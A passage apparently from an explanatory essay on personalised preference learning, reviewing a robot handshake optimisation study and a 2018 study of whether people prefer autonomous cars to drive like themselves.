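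Afterwards, 19 of the 25 people said they were happy with their handshake, five were neutral and one was displeased. Each person also compared it with six versions that had one setting changed, by 2 cm, 0.5 Hz or 40 units of stiffness, and preferred the original 71.5 per cent of the time. As with PReF, a shared taste could explain this result. If everyone liked a handshake of about 5 cm at 2 Hz, everyone would reject most of the altered versions. Participants didn't try each other's handshakes.

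The study did measure how the robot's foot actually moved, and some of the difference between people may have been lost in that movement. Because the person was holding the foot, its amplitude in the optimised handshakes was off from the intended amplitude by 49 per cent on average, or about 2.4 cm for a typical handshake. If the optima follow a bell curve, two participants' intended amplitudes typically differed by only 1.3 cm. Frequency was more accurate, with an average error of 14 per cent, or about 0.3 Hz, compared with a typical difference of 0.4 Hz between two people. Ruth and Omar might therefore be able to feel that one robot shakes faster than the other, but not that it was meant to shake harder.

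In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), participants first drove in several situations. At a later session, they experienced four driving styles as passengers: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know which style was theirs. They typically preferred a more defensive style than their own.

Those styles came from how people drove, not from a reward fitted to their judgements, so the study doesn't test personal rewards directly. It does show a risk in judging a person's policy against their own behaviour, which is how the benchmark of researchers' own titles works. The participants were also poor at recognising their own driving. The style they believed was theirs had little correlation with their actual style, but a strong correlation with the one they liked best. If Ruth and Omar ever take a blind test of their two policies,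 it would be more useful to ask which answer each of them wants than which policy is theirs, because they may not be able to tell.
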